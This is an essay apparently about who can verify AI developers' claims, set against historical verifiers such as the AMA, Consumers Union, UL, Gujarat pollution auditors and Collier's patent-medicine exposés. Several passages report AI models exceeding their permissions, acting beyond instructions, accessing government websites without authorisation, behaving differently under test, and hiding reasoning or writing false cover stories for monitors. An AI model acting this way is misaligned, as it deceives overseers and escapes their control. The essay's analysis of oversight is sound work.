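A leaderboard can overstate the winner's ability even if each developer submits only one model, because the top score usually reflects some luck. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect for 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified by repeatedly drawing random samples of the tasks and ranking the models again. The two leaders had tied at 79.2 per cent, which the researchers estimated was about 0.9 points too high. The benchmark's record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. The test could not reliably rank the 13 entries in the leading group against one another. A buyer can therefore ignore most announcements that a model has taken first place by half a point.

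### How the independent testers work

ARC Prize guards against leaked questions by testing frontier models on games it has not published. According to its testing policy, it requires developers to agree not to retain the games. It still expects some leakage because it has to send the games to the developers' computers, so it compares scores on public and hidden tasks and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It reports a single run at each setting, which prevents anyone from picking the best of several identical runs but leaves the score noisy. It also publishes replays so readers can follow the model's moves.

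Three academics review ARC Prize's methods, but not each result. ARC Prize's policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, yet every GPT-6 Astra run in the published results cost more than $17,000. The lapse is small, and anyone can spot it because ARC Prize publishes both figures.

Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the ones it has validated on its own computers. The missing 16 could shift a score by two or three points, so a small difference between Epoch's figure and a developer's doesn't show that either is wrong. Epoch substantially upgraded the software around the models in February 2026, so its older and newer scores are hard to compare. It also has its own mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, which OpenAI funded.

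The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranks models on an overall index and compares their costs. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), it placed Gemini 4 Neon third overall but found it about level with Claude Fable 5.2 as a coding agent, at roughly half the cost per task. A business choosing a coding agent would learn more from the coding comparison than from the overall rank.

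All three organisations choose their own tests, but they still depend on developers to run the model that customers get.

### Claims that outsiders can settle cheaply

A machine-checked proof avoids nearly all of these problems. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. No answer key can leak, and a proof found after a thousand failed attempts is as valid as one found on the first. Readers still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math described how its AI agents produced a computer-checked version of a 15,000-page proof about finite simple groups. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

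Other discoveries are hard to make but easy to confirm. The National Security Agency had supplied the "seeds", the numbers behind widely used American cryptography standards, without explanation, and some people suspected a hidden weakness. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that a Claude model had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock.

Filippo Valsorda, an engineer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result and described this in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). Anyone who knows the generator and its starting value can run the generator and compare its output with the published seeds. A match could hardly be a coincidence, because the seeds are much longer than a clock reading. Valsorda could therefore check the result without having access to Claude or trusting Anthropic.

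Such a check confirms the answer but not how the model reached it. Anthropic also said that the model took less than half an hour, which only the company's records can confirm. Similarly, a valid proof is good evidence that a model can prove hard theorems, but it doesn't show how often the model fails.

One example can prove that a model is able to do something, which is often all a capability claim requires. Few safety claims can be settled this way, because they are usually claims that a model will not do something, and no number of examples can prove that. Outsiders can still refute such a claim easily. If a developer says its model never helps with cyberattacks, one record of the public model doing so is enough.

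Developers often report how frequently a model misbehaves instead of claiming that it never does. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, described a new test based on the Hugging Face break-in. The test measured whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test shows a large improvement, but even 100 tries without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3 per cent, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

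Developers sometimes claim that a model is safe because it is not capable enough to be dangerous. Low test scores support that claim, so a developer can benefit from a test that is set up poorly. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software, but better memory was enough to raise its score to 99.9 per cent. A tester who used only the standard software would have underestimated the model. If a model fails a test of whether it can help make a weapon, outsiders need to know how hard the testers tried to make it succeed.

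## Who pays the verifier

Trying hard to make a model fail takes staff and computing time, and whoever pays for them may have a stake in the result. Critics worry most about "auditee pays", where the company being checked hires and pays the checker. A strict checker may then lose the client. But a verifier can depend on an industry without charging it a fee, as the AMA did, so it is more useful to ask who loses money when the verdict is unfavorable, and who loses when a favorable verdict turns out to be wrong.

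### The AMA's advertising income

Morris Fishbein, who edited the AMA's journal from 1924 to 1949, insisted that manufacturers could not pay "one cent" towards the examination of their products. He explained in the 1930s that the association paid for this work with income from its publications, mainly the *Journal*.

Because the *Journal* refused advertisements for drugs that the Council had rejected, each rejection could cost the AMA advertising income. At first the AMA had little to lose, since the *Journal* earned only $34,000 a year from advertising when George Simmons became its editor in 1899, according to *Rockefeller, the Flexner Report, and the American Medical Association*. Simmons also distrusted the drug trade and compared working with its advertisers to Faust's bargain with Mephistopheles.

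Approving a drug, on the other hand, could bring in an advertiser. *After All, What?!* (1910), an editorial in another medical journal, mocked the number and colour of the advertisements in one issue of the *Journal*. It suggested that manufacturers had learned to "stand in" with the association to stay in business. Many of the advertisements did not reveal what was in the drug, so a physician had to trust that the AMA's chemists had checked. The journal that published the editorial probably wanted the same advertisers, but the complaint about secrecy was reasonable.

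Under Fishbein, drug advertising paid for a growing share of the AMA's operating expenses. Blum (2025), in *Diabetic Bread, Goat Milk Formula, Soda, Sun Lamps, and Cigarettes*, a critical history of the *Journal*'s advertisements, gives infant formula as an example. The AMA's Committee on Foods required formula makers to advertise only to the medical profession. One could defend this rule as a way to make mothers rely on a physician instead of an advertisement. It also led manufacturers to advertise in the AMA's own *Journal*, where formula was one of the most advertised products for many years.

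### The end of the Seal of Acceptance

Products that met the AMA's standards could carry its Seal of Acceptance. According to *Chainsaw vs. Sawbones* (Wolinsky, 1997), the programme ran from 1930 to 1955, and the AMA's board ended it for fear of lawsuits from people injured by products with the seal. Wolinsky, a *Chicago Sun-Times* reporter, was writing for a chiropractic newspaper whose readers generally disliked the AMA, but he could have given a more damaging motive than fear of lawsuits.

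The fear was also realistic. In 1969 a California appeals court allowed a woman who had slipped in her new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, because the shoes had carried the magazine's seal.

Dropping the seal also helped the AMA commercially, because the *Journal* no longer had to turn away advertisements for drugs that the Council had not accepted. In 1963 the AMA grossed $10.1 million from advertising in its twelve scientific journals and its monthly for laymen, which made it the world's largest publisher of prescription-drug advertisements (Ruge, in *Regulation of Prescription Drug Advertising*). This was about 300 times the 1899 figure, or more than 70 times after adjusting for inflation.

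These figures cannot show how much the AMA gained by dropping the seal, because they are 64 years apart and the earlier one covers a single journal. Companies also brought out far more new drugs after the Second World War, so advertising would have grown anyway. Yearly figures for the 1950s would be better evidence, especially if they separated drugs the Council had accepted from those it had not.

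The seal disappeared just as physicians needed it more. By the mid-1960s the FDA was clearing about eighty new drugs a year, and the industry was spending an estimated $750 million a year on promotion, about $3,000 per doctor. A survey for the AMA found that journal advertisements were among doctors' largest sources of information about new drugs. Charles May, a physician whom Ruge quotes, asked whether it was wise for the profession to rely so heavily on manufacturers to support its journals and societies.

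Editors replied that they could accept advertising money without letting advertisers influence them. *Swinging Copy and Sober Science*, a 1969 defence by the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, acknowledged that advertising covered about 75 per cent of that journal's costs but denied that advertisers swayed its editors. It conceded that there were sound business reasons to depend less on advertisers.

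The AMA's conduct gives some reason for suspicion. Ruge observed that the AMA generally supported the industry against the FDA and urged doctors to prescribe drugs by trade name. Drug advertisements existed largely to teach doctors those names, and the same drug could cost several times as much under its trade name. A survey of 100 Chicago drug retailers found that prescribing by generic name did not necessarily save money, but the AMA had commissioned it. However, the AMA had long opposed government involvement in medicine, so it might have sided with the industry even without the advertising.

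The AMA did sometimes turn advertisers away. From January 1954 it refused tobacco advertisements, which cost it about $115,000 a year, according to *Time*'s *Out with the Weed*. The loss was small, equal to little more than one per cent of its advertising income in 1963. The refusal also came late, since the *Journal* had published major reviews on smoking and lung cancer as early as 1941.

The AMA probably became more lenient with its advertisers than with everyone else. It lost no advertising by exposing Van Bysterveld, who diagnosed disease from vials of dyed water and would never have bought space in the *Journal*, but a harsh verdict on a large drug company could cost it advertising revenue. This would explain how the association could keep pursuing quacks for twenty years after it stopped certifying drugs.

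In 1997 the AMA agreed to put its logo on heating pads, blood-pressure monitors and other products from the appliance maker Sunbeam in return for a royalty on sales. It did not plan to test them. According to market research cited in an internal memo about such deals, the AMA's name made a product more credible to the public. After nine days of criticism the AMA asked to be released from the contract, and Sunbeam sued for at least $20 million. The AMA dismissed three senior executives and later paid $9.9 million to settle. A royalty is a particularly bad way to pay a verifier, because the AMA would have lost money whenever it discouraged a customer from buying.

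### Good Housekeeping, Consumers Union and Underwriters Laboratories

*Good Housekeeping*, a women's magazine, tested household products and awarded seals to those it approved. Like the AMA, it sold advertising to companies whose products it judged. In 1939 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, brought a case against the magazine's publisher, Hearst Magazines. The commission objected that the magazine promised more with its seals and guarantees than its tests could support, and that it had printed exaggerated claims in advertisements it guaranteed. In 1941 the commission ordered Hearst to stop these practices.

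The magazine then replaced its "tested and approved" seals with one that promised a refund or replacement if a product was defective or not as advertised. This more modest promise helped a buyer with a broken toaster. It would have helped someone who had taken a useless medicine much less, because buyers can claim a refund only after noticing that the product has failed.

Consumers Union, founded in 1936, avoided both kinds of dependence. It bought its samples in ordinary shops, took no advertising and got most of its income from what readers paid for its magazine, now called *Consumer Reports*, so it could rate a product badly without losing income. It also forbade companies to quote its ratings in advertisements, which gave manufacturers little reason to seek its favor. Wolinsky reported that when the AMA announced the Sunbeam deal, Consumers Union pointed out that Sunbeam's blood-pressure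 monitors were not the best it had tested.

Independence from manufacturers' money did not guarantee that *Consumer Reports*' tests were accurate. In January 2007 the magazine announced that most of the infant car seats it had tested had failed, some disastrously, in side-impact crashes at 38 miles per hour. Federal officials found that the tests had simulated crashes at more than 70 miles per hour, and the magazine withdrew the report within two weeks. The officials could catch the error because the magazine had published its test speed and they could repeat the test.

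Relying on readers for income also limits what a verifier can afford to check. People will pay to learn which washing machine to buy, but few would subscribe to find out whether a developer's unreleased model is safe.

Underwriters Laboratories, now UL, is the best evidence that industry fees do not always lead to capture, in which a verifier comes to serve those it checks. Fire insurers sent an electrical engineer, William Merrill, to inspect the wiring at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair. The next year he set up the laboratory with money from insurers. Manufacturers later paid to have their products tested, and their fees came to support the laboratory.

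UL stayed honest, at least in its early decades, because insurers paid when approved equipment started a fire. Insurers would have stopped trusting a laboratory that passed dangerous wiring, and manufacturers would then have had little reason to pay for its mark, even though they might have wanted lenient tests for their own products.

UL could still be fooled. In 1980 the new owner of Federal Pacific Electric, a maker of circuit breakers, disclosed that the company had gotten UL's approval by cheating on the tests, so this was not a case of UL going easy on a paying client. UL depends less on insurers today. It competes with other laboratories for manufacturers' business, and its commercial arm, UL Solutions, has been publicly traded since 2024. Its early record is therefore only weak evidence of how a new testing company would behave without insurers behind it.

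| Verifier | Main income for testing | What it loses by failing a product | Who pays if it wrongly passes one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMA Council | Advertising and other income from publications | Possible advertising | Patients |
| *Good Housekeeping* | Advertising and readers | Possible advertising | Buyers, and the magazine when it owes a refund |
| Consumers Union | Readers | Almost nothing | Readers, who may then cancel |
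| Early Underwriters Laboratories | Insurers, then manufacturers' fees | Perhaps a client's later business | Insurers, as well as fire victims |

### The Gujarat pollution trial

These histories differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of who pays the verifier. The best experimental evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required many factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors sent their readings to the state's pollution regulator, but the factories chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

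Their sample was 473 plants. They left 240 under the old system and randomly chose the other 233 for the new one, which lasted two years. For these plants, the researchers made several changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers measured the same pollutants again at a random sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit.
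- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers' readings.

The engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. The ordinary auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants broke the limit for particulates, which are fine particles of soot and dust, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if they were inventing numbers that would pass.

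Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that they knew how to measure pollution properly and that the old incentives had led them to misreport it. Plants also cut their emissions by a modest average of about 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of reductions at the dirtiest plants. In 2015 the regulator added random assignment of auditors to its rules.

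The trial shows that the whole package worked, but it cannot show how much central payment or any other part contributed, because the researchers changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much, and the chance of being caught, all for the same plants. If nobody had been likely to check, an auditor paid from a central fund might still have written down a convenient number to avoid the trouble of measuring. Re-checks might also have produced much of the improvement even if the plants had kept paying.

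### Money, free access and staff in AI evaluation

According to Brundage and colleagues, most organisations that assess AI get their funding from a mix of philanthropy and payments from frontier developers. METR relies on donations and has not taken payment from developers for its evaluations, so it loses no fee if it gives a harsh review. In this respect it is closer to Consumers Union than to the auditors in Gujarat, although it still depends on developers for access.

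Free use of models is a payment in kind. METR accepted $400,000 worth for the Hugging Face investigation, and without it would have had to raise the money or read fewer transcripts. The credit was less tempting than cash because METR could not spend it on rent or salaries. Still, a developer that can choose which evaluators get free access can reward the agreeable ones.

A rule that applied to every qualified evaluator would remove much of this leverage. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a partial step towards such a rule. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that the code requires developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access for testing. But signing is voluntary, and Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. Developers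 also have some say over who counts as qualified.

AVERI, which promotes AI audits, has different interests. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to fund 14 staff for two years. Its announced backers included foundations, investors and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialised insurer, but no frontier developer. The insurer was writing standards for AI companies, and AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, said it valued audits as a way to check compliance with those standards. The insurer may therefore gain business if audits spread, which is a reason to read AVERI's proposals carefully. However, AVERI does not plan to conduct audits, so it isn't competing for the fees.

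AVERI also accepts gifts from current and former employees of frontier developers, provided they are not executives. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Some may have given for that reason, but staff of AI companies often hold shares in their employers, so their gifts are not entirely independent of the companies' success.

Staff also move between developers and verifiers. Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI, and Beth Barnes, who founded METR, also worked there. People with this experience know which questions to ask, and the field still needs them. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier models, with between 21 and 50 of them at METR.

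Movement in the other direction, from verifier to developer, is more worrying. Kahn reported that developers often hire away the few people qualified to audit them. An evaluator who hopes for such an offer has a financial reason to be agreeable, even if his present employer takes no money from the industry. The AMA had a similar problem. After it forced Fishbein out in 1949, he became a paid consultant to the cigarette maker Lorillard. The *Journal* had carried cigarette advertisements under him.

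Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. These would help, but a long ban on working for developers would probably also discourage good engineers from becoming auditors. One remedy is to pay auditors more, which makes it more important to settle who pays them.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. In December OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25 per cent of them, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

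Epoch's contract had prevented it from saying so earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. Epoch admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors, and in January 2025 it published the terms. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions to all but 50. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems or solutions. Epoch would hold back the other 50 solutions to check whether OpenAI's models did suspiciously well on the rest.

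This is a sensible precaution, but 50 problems can reveal only a large discrepancy. Suppose a model's true success rate is 25 per cent on both sets. The standard error of the difference between its two scores is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 50 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 250) ≈ 0.067

or 6.7 percentage points. The scores would therefore have to differ by about 13 points before anyone could be reasonably confident that the cause was not chance. A model that had gained five or ten points from leaked solutions would usually escape notice.

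Epoch's later conduct is more reassuring. When OpenAI released o3 publicly in April 2025, Epoch tested it and found that it scored about 10 per cent, far below the 25 per cent OpenAI had reported. The gap does not prove that OpenAI cheated, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed. But Epoch published a result that embarrassed its funder, which a captured verifier would have been unlikely to do.

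Secrecy did the most damage. Mathematicians could not choose whether to help OpenAI, and readers of the December announcement could not take OpenAI's connection to the test into account. Epoch would have given up little by insisting on disclosure before signing. Disclosure would not have fixed the unequal access, since OpenAI could still study problems that its rivals had never seen.

### Alternatives to auditee pays

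Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they check may approve those companies' claims without real scrutiny. They list other possible sources of funding, including insurers, funds run by a regulator, levies on the whole industry and large business customers in high-stakes fields. They do not yet recommend any of these options because there is little evidence about which would work.

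They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, and call insurers "natural principals" for auditors because insurers want to know the true risk. UL's early history supports this view, but fires were common enough for insurers to learn which equipment caused them. Insurers have no comparable record of AI catastrophes. An insurer also loses only what its policy covers. If a policy pays at most $100 million and an accident does $10 billion of damage, the insurer bears one per cent of the loss. It therefore has good reason to pay for checks on ordinary failures, such as a model that deletes a client's files, but much less reason to care about the largest ones.

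Business customers are similarly limited. A bank that buys a coding model will want to know whether the code is secure and may be able to demand an audit as a condition of the contract, but it has little reason to pay for checks on harm to outsiders.

A levy would address those harms better, because developers could not withdraw their money after a bad verdict. It need not be large. AVERI's budget works out at about $460,000 per employee per year. At that cost, a levy of $10 million a year on each of five developers would pay for more than 100 auditors, at least twice Brundage and colleagues' estimate of METR's staff. Somebody would still have to choose the auditors, and a fund controlled by an industry body might choose lenient ones for every developer.

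The Gujarat trial suggests having the fund assign auditors at random and pay to have some of their work repeated. Re-checks would work well for claims that another team can test in the same way, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests. They would be harder to use for judging whether a model has hidden goals. In Gujarat a second engineer could measure the same chimney, but two honest teams of AI evaluators could read the same transcripts and disagree. If auditors lost pay whenever a second team disagreed, they might learn to give the most conventional answer.

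Random assignment would also protect auditors less than it did in Gujarat, because there are so few frontier developers. If each developer were randomly assigned one of five qualified organisations every year, each organisation could expect to audit the same developer about once every five years. Between audits, it might still need that developer's models for its other research.

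## Press exposés and the newspapers' dependence on advertising

Medicine sellers were among newspapers' best advertisers in 1905, so a paper that exposed them risked losing much of its income. Newspapers otherwise seemed well placed to check the sellers' claims, since they had reporters across the country and did not compete for patients. But the most damaging investigations appeared in national magazines. The best known was *Collier's* series of six articles by Samuel Hopkins Adams, which ran from October 1905 to February 1906.

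### How Adams investigated Liquozone

Adams used chemists' analyses, but he also spent much of his time writing to people the sellers had quoted. His article on Liquozone, a very dilute acid that its makers sold as a germ killer, combined both methods with an experiment.

The makers said an overwhelming number of medical authorities endorsed Liquozone. Adams wrote to the supposed endorsers. Hull House, a Chicago charity that the company listed as a constant user, had never used it and had already protested. The Evanston Hospital knew nothing about it. "Dr." Porter of Tampa was a veterinary surgeon. A Georgia physician did praise Liquozone in a letter, but someone had struck out the part where he said it had not worked for him.

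A young physician at Michael Reese Hospital took $25 to test whether Liquozone killed germs in laboratory cultures. He certified that it did, but told the company's agent that it would be worthless as a medicine. The head of a Chicago laboratory later quoted the certificate as a report by the hospital itself. The test was probably accurate, since acid does kill germs in a test tube, but it didn't show whether Liquozone killed germs inside a patient, which is what buyers wanted to know.

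*Collier's* waited more than four months for the company to prove its claim. The company offered one experiment on two guinea pigs infected with anthrax, in which the treated animal outlived the other by several hours. *Collier's* then arranged larger tests at Lederle Laboratories in New York, and a doctor representing the company took part.

| Infection | Given Liquozone | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
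| Anthrax | 12 of 12 died | 12 of 12 died |
| Anthrax, from a culture the company supplied | 4 of 4 died | 4 of 4 died |
| Diphtheria | 6 of 6 died | 1 of 3 died |
| Tuberculosis | 4 of 4 developed the disease | 4 of 4 developed the disease |

The company's doctor had chosen which animals to treat in the first test, so he had no grounds to complain that *Collier's* had picked the weakest. He said afterwards that the tests were fair and showed that Liquozone was totally ineffective as an internal germicide.

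The laboratory and Adams also concluded, on weaker evidence, that Liquozone lowered the animals' resistance. If Liquozone had made no difference to the diphtheria, there would still have been a one-in-12 chance that both survivors were among the three untreated animals. The anthrax tests could also have missed a small benefit, because the infection killed every untreated animal within two days. But the company had advertised a cure, which should have saved at least some of the animals.

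Adams's evidence on headache powders was more uneven. He listed 23 people who had died between October 1903 and August 1905 after taking medicines that contained acetanilid, with their towns and the dates. He compiled the list from newspapers, which had nearly always left out the name of the remedy, so readers could not easily check the list. In one well-documented case, a Philadelphia girl of 18 took two Orangeine powders, as the printed advice directed, and died within three hours. The coroner attributed her death to kidney and heart disease aggravated by acetanilid.

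Adams also blamed the powders for much of New York City's death rate from heart failure, which was 1.34 per thousand people in 1902. He gave no earlier rate for comparison, so his claim was little more than a guess.

He also tested testimonials by writing to 15 people whose published letters credited Dr. Pierce's Golden Medical Discovery with helping their consumption. Seven letters came back undelivered, one marked "Deceased", and only two people confirmed that the medicine had worked. A reader who wanted to question these witnesses would often have failed to find them, though undelivered letters don't prove fraud, since people move house.

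### The red clause

*Collier's* also explained why newspapers had told their readers so little of this. Mark Sullivan's *The Patent Medicine Conspiracy Against Freedom of the Press* (1905) described a debate in the Massachusetts legislature in March 1905 on a bill to make sellers list each medicine's contents on the bottle. About twenty members spoke. One passed round a bottle of Peruna so his colleagues could judge whether it was a "cheap cocktail", as a state health official had said. The Springfield *Republican* was the only daily newspaper in the state to report the debate.

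The full article, reprinted with Adams's series, traced this silence to the newspapers' advertising contracts. Frank Cheney, who made Hall's Catarrh Cure and was president of the Proprietary Association, printed a clause in red across his contracts that voided them if the state or federal government passed a law restricting the sale of proprietary medicines. A newspaper would therefore lose his advertising if such a law passed, even if the newspaper had not supported it.

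Cheney told the association that when a bill in Illinois threatened to cost him $300, he wrote to about forty papers and asked them to look at their contracts. "The next week every one of them had an article," he said, and the man behind the bill "had to go".

Cheney's example is less damning than it sounds, because the newspapers may have defeated an attempt at extortion. According to Adams, Cheney had called the measure a strike bill, meaning one that a legislator introduces in order to be paid to drop it. Massachusetts is a clearer case, because its legislators wanted honest labels. In February 1905 Cheney wrote to the state's newspapers, named five bills and referred the publishers to their contracts. One publisher printed a fierce editorial, sent a marked copy to every legislator, and warned his own representative that he would lose the paper's favour if he supported the bill.

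After *Collier's* reproduced one of his contracts, Cheney wrote to the editor of the Emporia *Gazette* in Kansas that the clause was only a business precaution. He estimated that he spent $8,000 a year on advertising in more than 500 Kansas publications, all under three-year contracts, and he didn't want to keep paying if a new law stopped his sales there. That is a sensible reason, but it doesn't explain why he had told the association that his point was "merely to shift the responsibility" for fighting bills, or why he reminded newspapers of the clause while legislators were still debating.

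Cheney's figures also suggest that he had little power on his own, since he was paying each Kansas publication only about $16 a year. But other makers used similar contracts. Sullivan reproduced three with identically worded clauses, from the makers of Ayer's and Hood's sarsaparillas and from a Dr. Munyon. The clauses also let the seller cancel if anything "detrimental" to its interests appeared anywhere in the paper. When the Cleveland *Press* ran critical articles about the drug trade, six makers cancelled their advertising within 48 hours. The paper lost more than $18,000, and its owner promised to print no more such articles.

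Sullivan estimated that newspapers received $40 million a year from patent medicines, which is probably somewhat too high. Dr. Humphreys, a patent-medicine maker, said that sellers spent between a third and a half of their receipts on advertising. On Sullivan's own estimate of $75 million in wholesale sales, that would be between $25 million and $37.5 million. Even the lower figure would have made many publishers cautious.

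Some newspapers defied the sellers. North Dakota passed a labelling law in 1905 even though, by Cheney's account, every paper he advertised in there had signed the red clause. Sullivan thought this was because the state's papers were small and one man usually served as both editor and business manager. That cannot be the whole explanation, since small country papers in Wisconsin wrote editorials against a similar bill at the urging of the city dailies.

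### Why magazines could publish what newspapers would not

Many small newspapers depended on patent-medicine advertising, but national magazines had other advertisers. As Law and Libecap explain, faster presses, cheaper illustrations and lower postal rates made it possible to sell a magazine across the whole country. Makers of consumer goods wanted to reach those readers and paid enough for advertising that a copy often cost less than ten cents. Exposés attracted more readers, which made the advertising space more valuable. *Collier's* could therefore profit from attacking patent-medicine advertisers.

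*Collier's* was thus independent of the medicine trade but not of advertisers in general. Magazines were not necessarily more principled than newspapers, and Adams found cheap weeklies and religious papers among the worst offenders. He counted 19 medical advertisements that he considered dubious at best in about six issues of the *Christian Endeavor World*, although its manager said the paper turned away thousands of dollars' worth of misleading ones every year.

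A rich St. Louis businessman tried to overcome the newspapers' silence by ordering advertising agents to place an exposé from the *Ladies' Home Journal* in every newspaper in the country, at the usual advertising rates. It appeared only in a few obscure papers in Texas. The Proprietary Association later commended publishers for refusing such advertisements.

### Did the exposés change votes in the Senate?

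On 21 February 1906, four days after *Collier's* published the last of the six articles, the Senate passed the bill that became the Food and Drugs Act. The AMA's journal reprinted the articles, and women's groups and other consumers sent Congress many petitions, but none of this shows that the articles changed senators' votes.

Law and Libecap looked for an effect by comparing the 1906 vote with one from 3 March 1903, on whether to consider a very similar bill. For each vote, they estimated how a senator's choice related to conditions in his state, such as how much patent medicine it produced. They measured support for reform partly by dues paid to the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which objected to the alcohol in patent medicines.

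A positive coefficient in the table means that senators from states with higher values of that variable were more likely to vote yes, other things being equal. The standard error, in brackets, shows how uncertain the estimate is.

| Condition in the senator's state | 1903 | 1906 | Change | Change divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent-medicine production per person | −0.73 (0.31) | −0.20 (0.22) | 0.53 | 1.4 |
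| Temperance-union dues per thousand people | 1.30 (0.95) | 3.87 (1.34) | 2.57 | 1.6 |

The coefficient for medicine production was statistically significant in 1903 but not in 1906, while the coefficient for temperance dues was significant only in 1906. Law and Libecap took this as support for their view that the exposés had made it harder for senators to side with the sellers and had prompted reformers to press for the bill.

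This inference is weaker than it looks. An estimate can pass the test of significance one year and fail it the next without having changed much. The proper question is whether the change itself is larger than chance would explain. As a rough check, the standard error of a change is

√(SE₁₉₀₃² + SE₁₉₀₆²)

which comes to 0.38 for medicine production and 1.64 for temperance dues. A change usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, and neither is. The check assumes that errors in the two years are unrelated. Many of the same senators voted both times, so the true standard errors may be smaller and the changes more convincing than they appear here. (Law and Libecap also converted their coefficients into changes in the probability of a yes vote, but those figures do not match the coefficients. For physicians in 1906, even the sign is different.)

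A third result seems to support them more strongly, but it depends on only six senators, from the three states that made blended whiskey. Producers of blended whiskey also opposed the bill. The coefficient for these states went from −6.76 to −0.26. A coefficient as extreme as −6.76 probably means that none of the six voted yes in 1903. If even one or two had voted differently, the estimate would have been far less extreme.

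The two votes also differed in kind. The 1903 vote was procedural and came a day before that Congress ended, so some senators may have voted no simply because time was short. In 1906 the bill passed 63 to 4, but Law and Libecap's data show only 71 per cent of senators voting yes, so they seem to have counted absent senators as opponents. Their 1906 coefficients may therefore reflect absence more than opposition, although a senator who disliked a popular bill might well have stayed away on purpose.

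Even a clear change between 1903 and 1906 would not show that Adams caused it. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, about filthy conditions in Chicago's meat-packing plants, ran as a serial before it came out as a book in early 1906. Law and Libecap credit it with part of the public anger, and President Roosevelt was also pressing his party to support the bill. A better test would be whether senators changed their votes more often in states where *Collier's* had more readers. The exposés probably helped pass the law, as the petitions and the timing both suggest, but the Senate votes add little to that evidence.

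### What readers did with the information

Adams believed that the patent-medicine trade would collapse within five years if newspapers, magazines and medical journals all refused its advertisements. They never all did, so his prediction was not tested. He also reported that the Pittsburgh *Gazette* stopped taking the advertisements as a trial, but took them again because it got no support from the public.

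Readers could influence a newspaper when its advertisements embarrassed them. In Auburn, New York, several subscribers to the *Citizen* complained about an indecent advertisement for Juven Pills. The paper refused to run it again, and the advertiser meekly accepted the decision. Adams thought the public would do best to start by objecting to indecency. He was probably right about the tactics, but readers can judge indecency for themselves. Respectable-looking advertisements for worthless medicines were a harder problem.

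The law that followed the exposés did not solve this problem either, since the government had great difficulty enforcing it against patent medicines.

### Leaks about unreleased AI models

A reporter usually needs someone inside the company to learn about a model that a developer has not released. Sullivan depended on private documents too. He quoted the minutes of the Proprietary Association's meetings, in which one member advised against putting Cheney's plan on record. He withheld the names of the newspapers whose contracts he reproduced, to protect their publishers from the sellers.

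On 28 September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

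The leak was about one model and one decision, so OpenAI could easily confirm or deny it. Once a named official explained the decision, readers no longer had to trust the *Journal*'s sources.

It is harder to say how much the public would have learned without the *Journal*. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the Associated Press story by Beaumont (2026), opened with OpenAI saying that it was delaying the model, and credited the *Journal* only later. A hurried reader could have thought that OpenAI had volunteered the news. OpenAI might have volunteered it soon, since its chief executive was due to address a software developers' conference the next day. The company had also recently disclosed other unflattering facts, including that its AI agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. But it had not announced the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra when the *Journal*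 published.

In November, the news site Axios published a much broader report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release them. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

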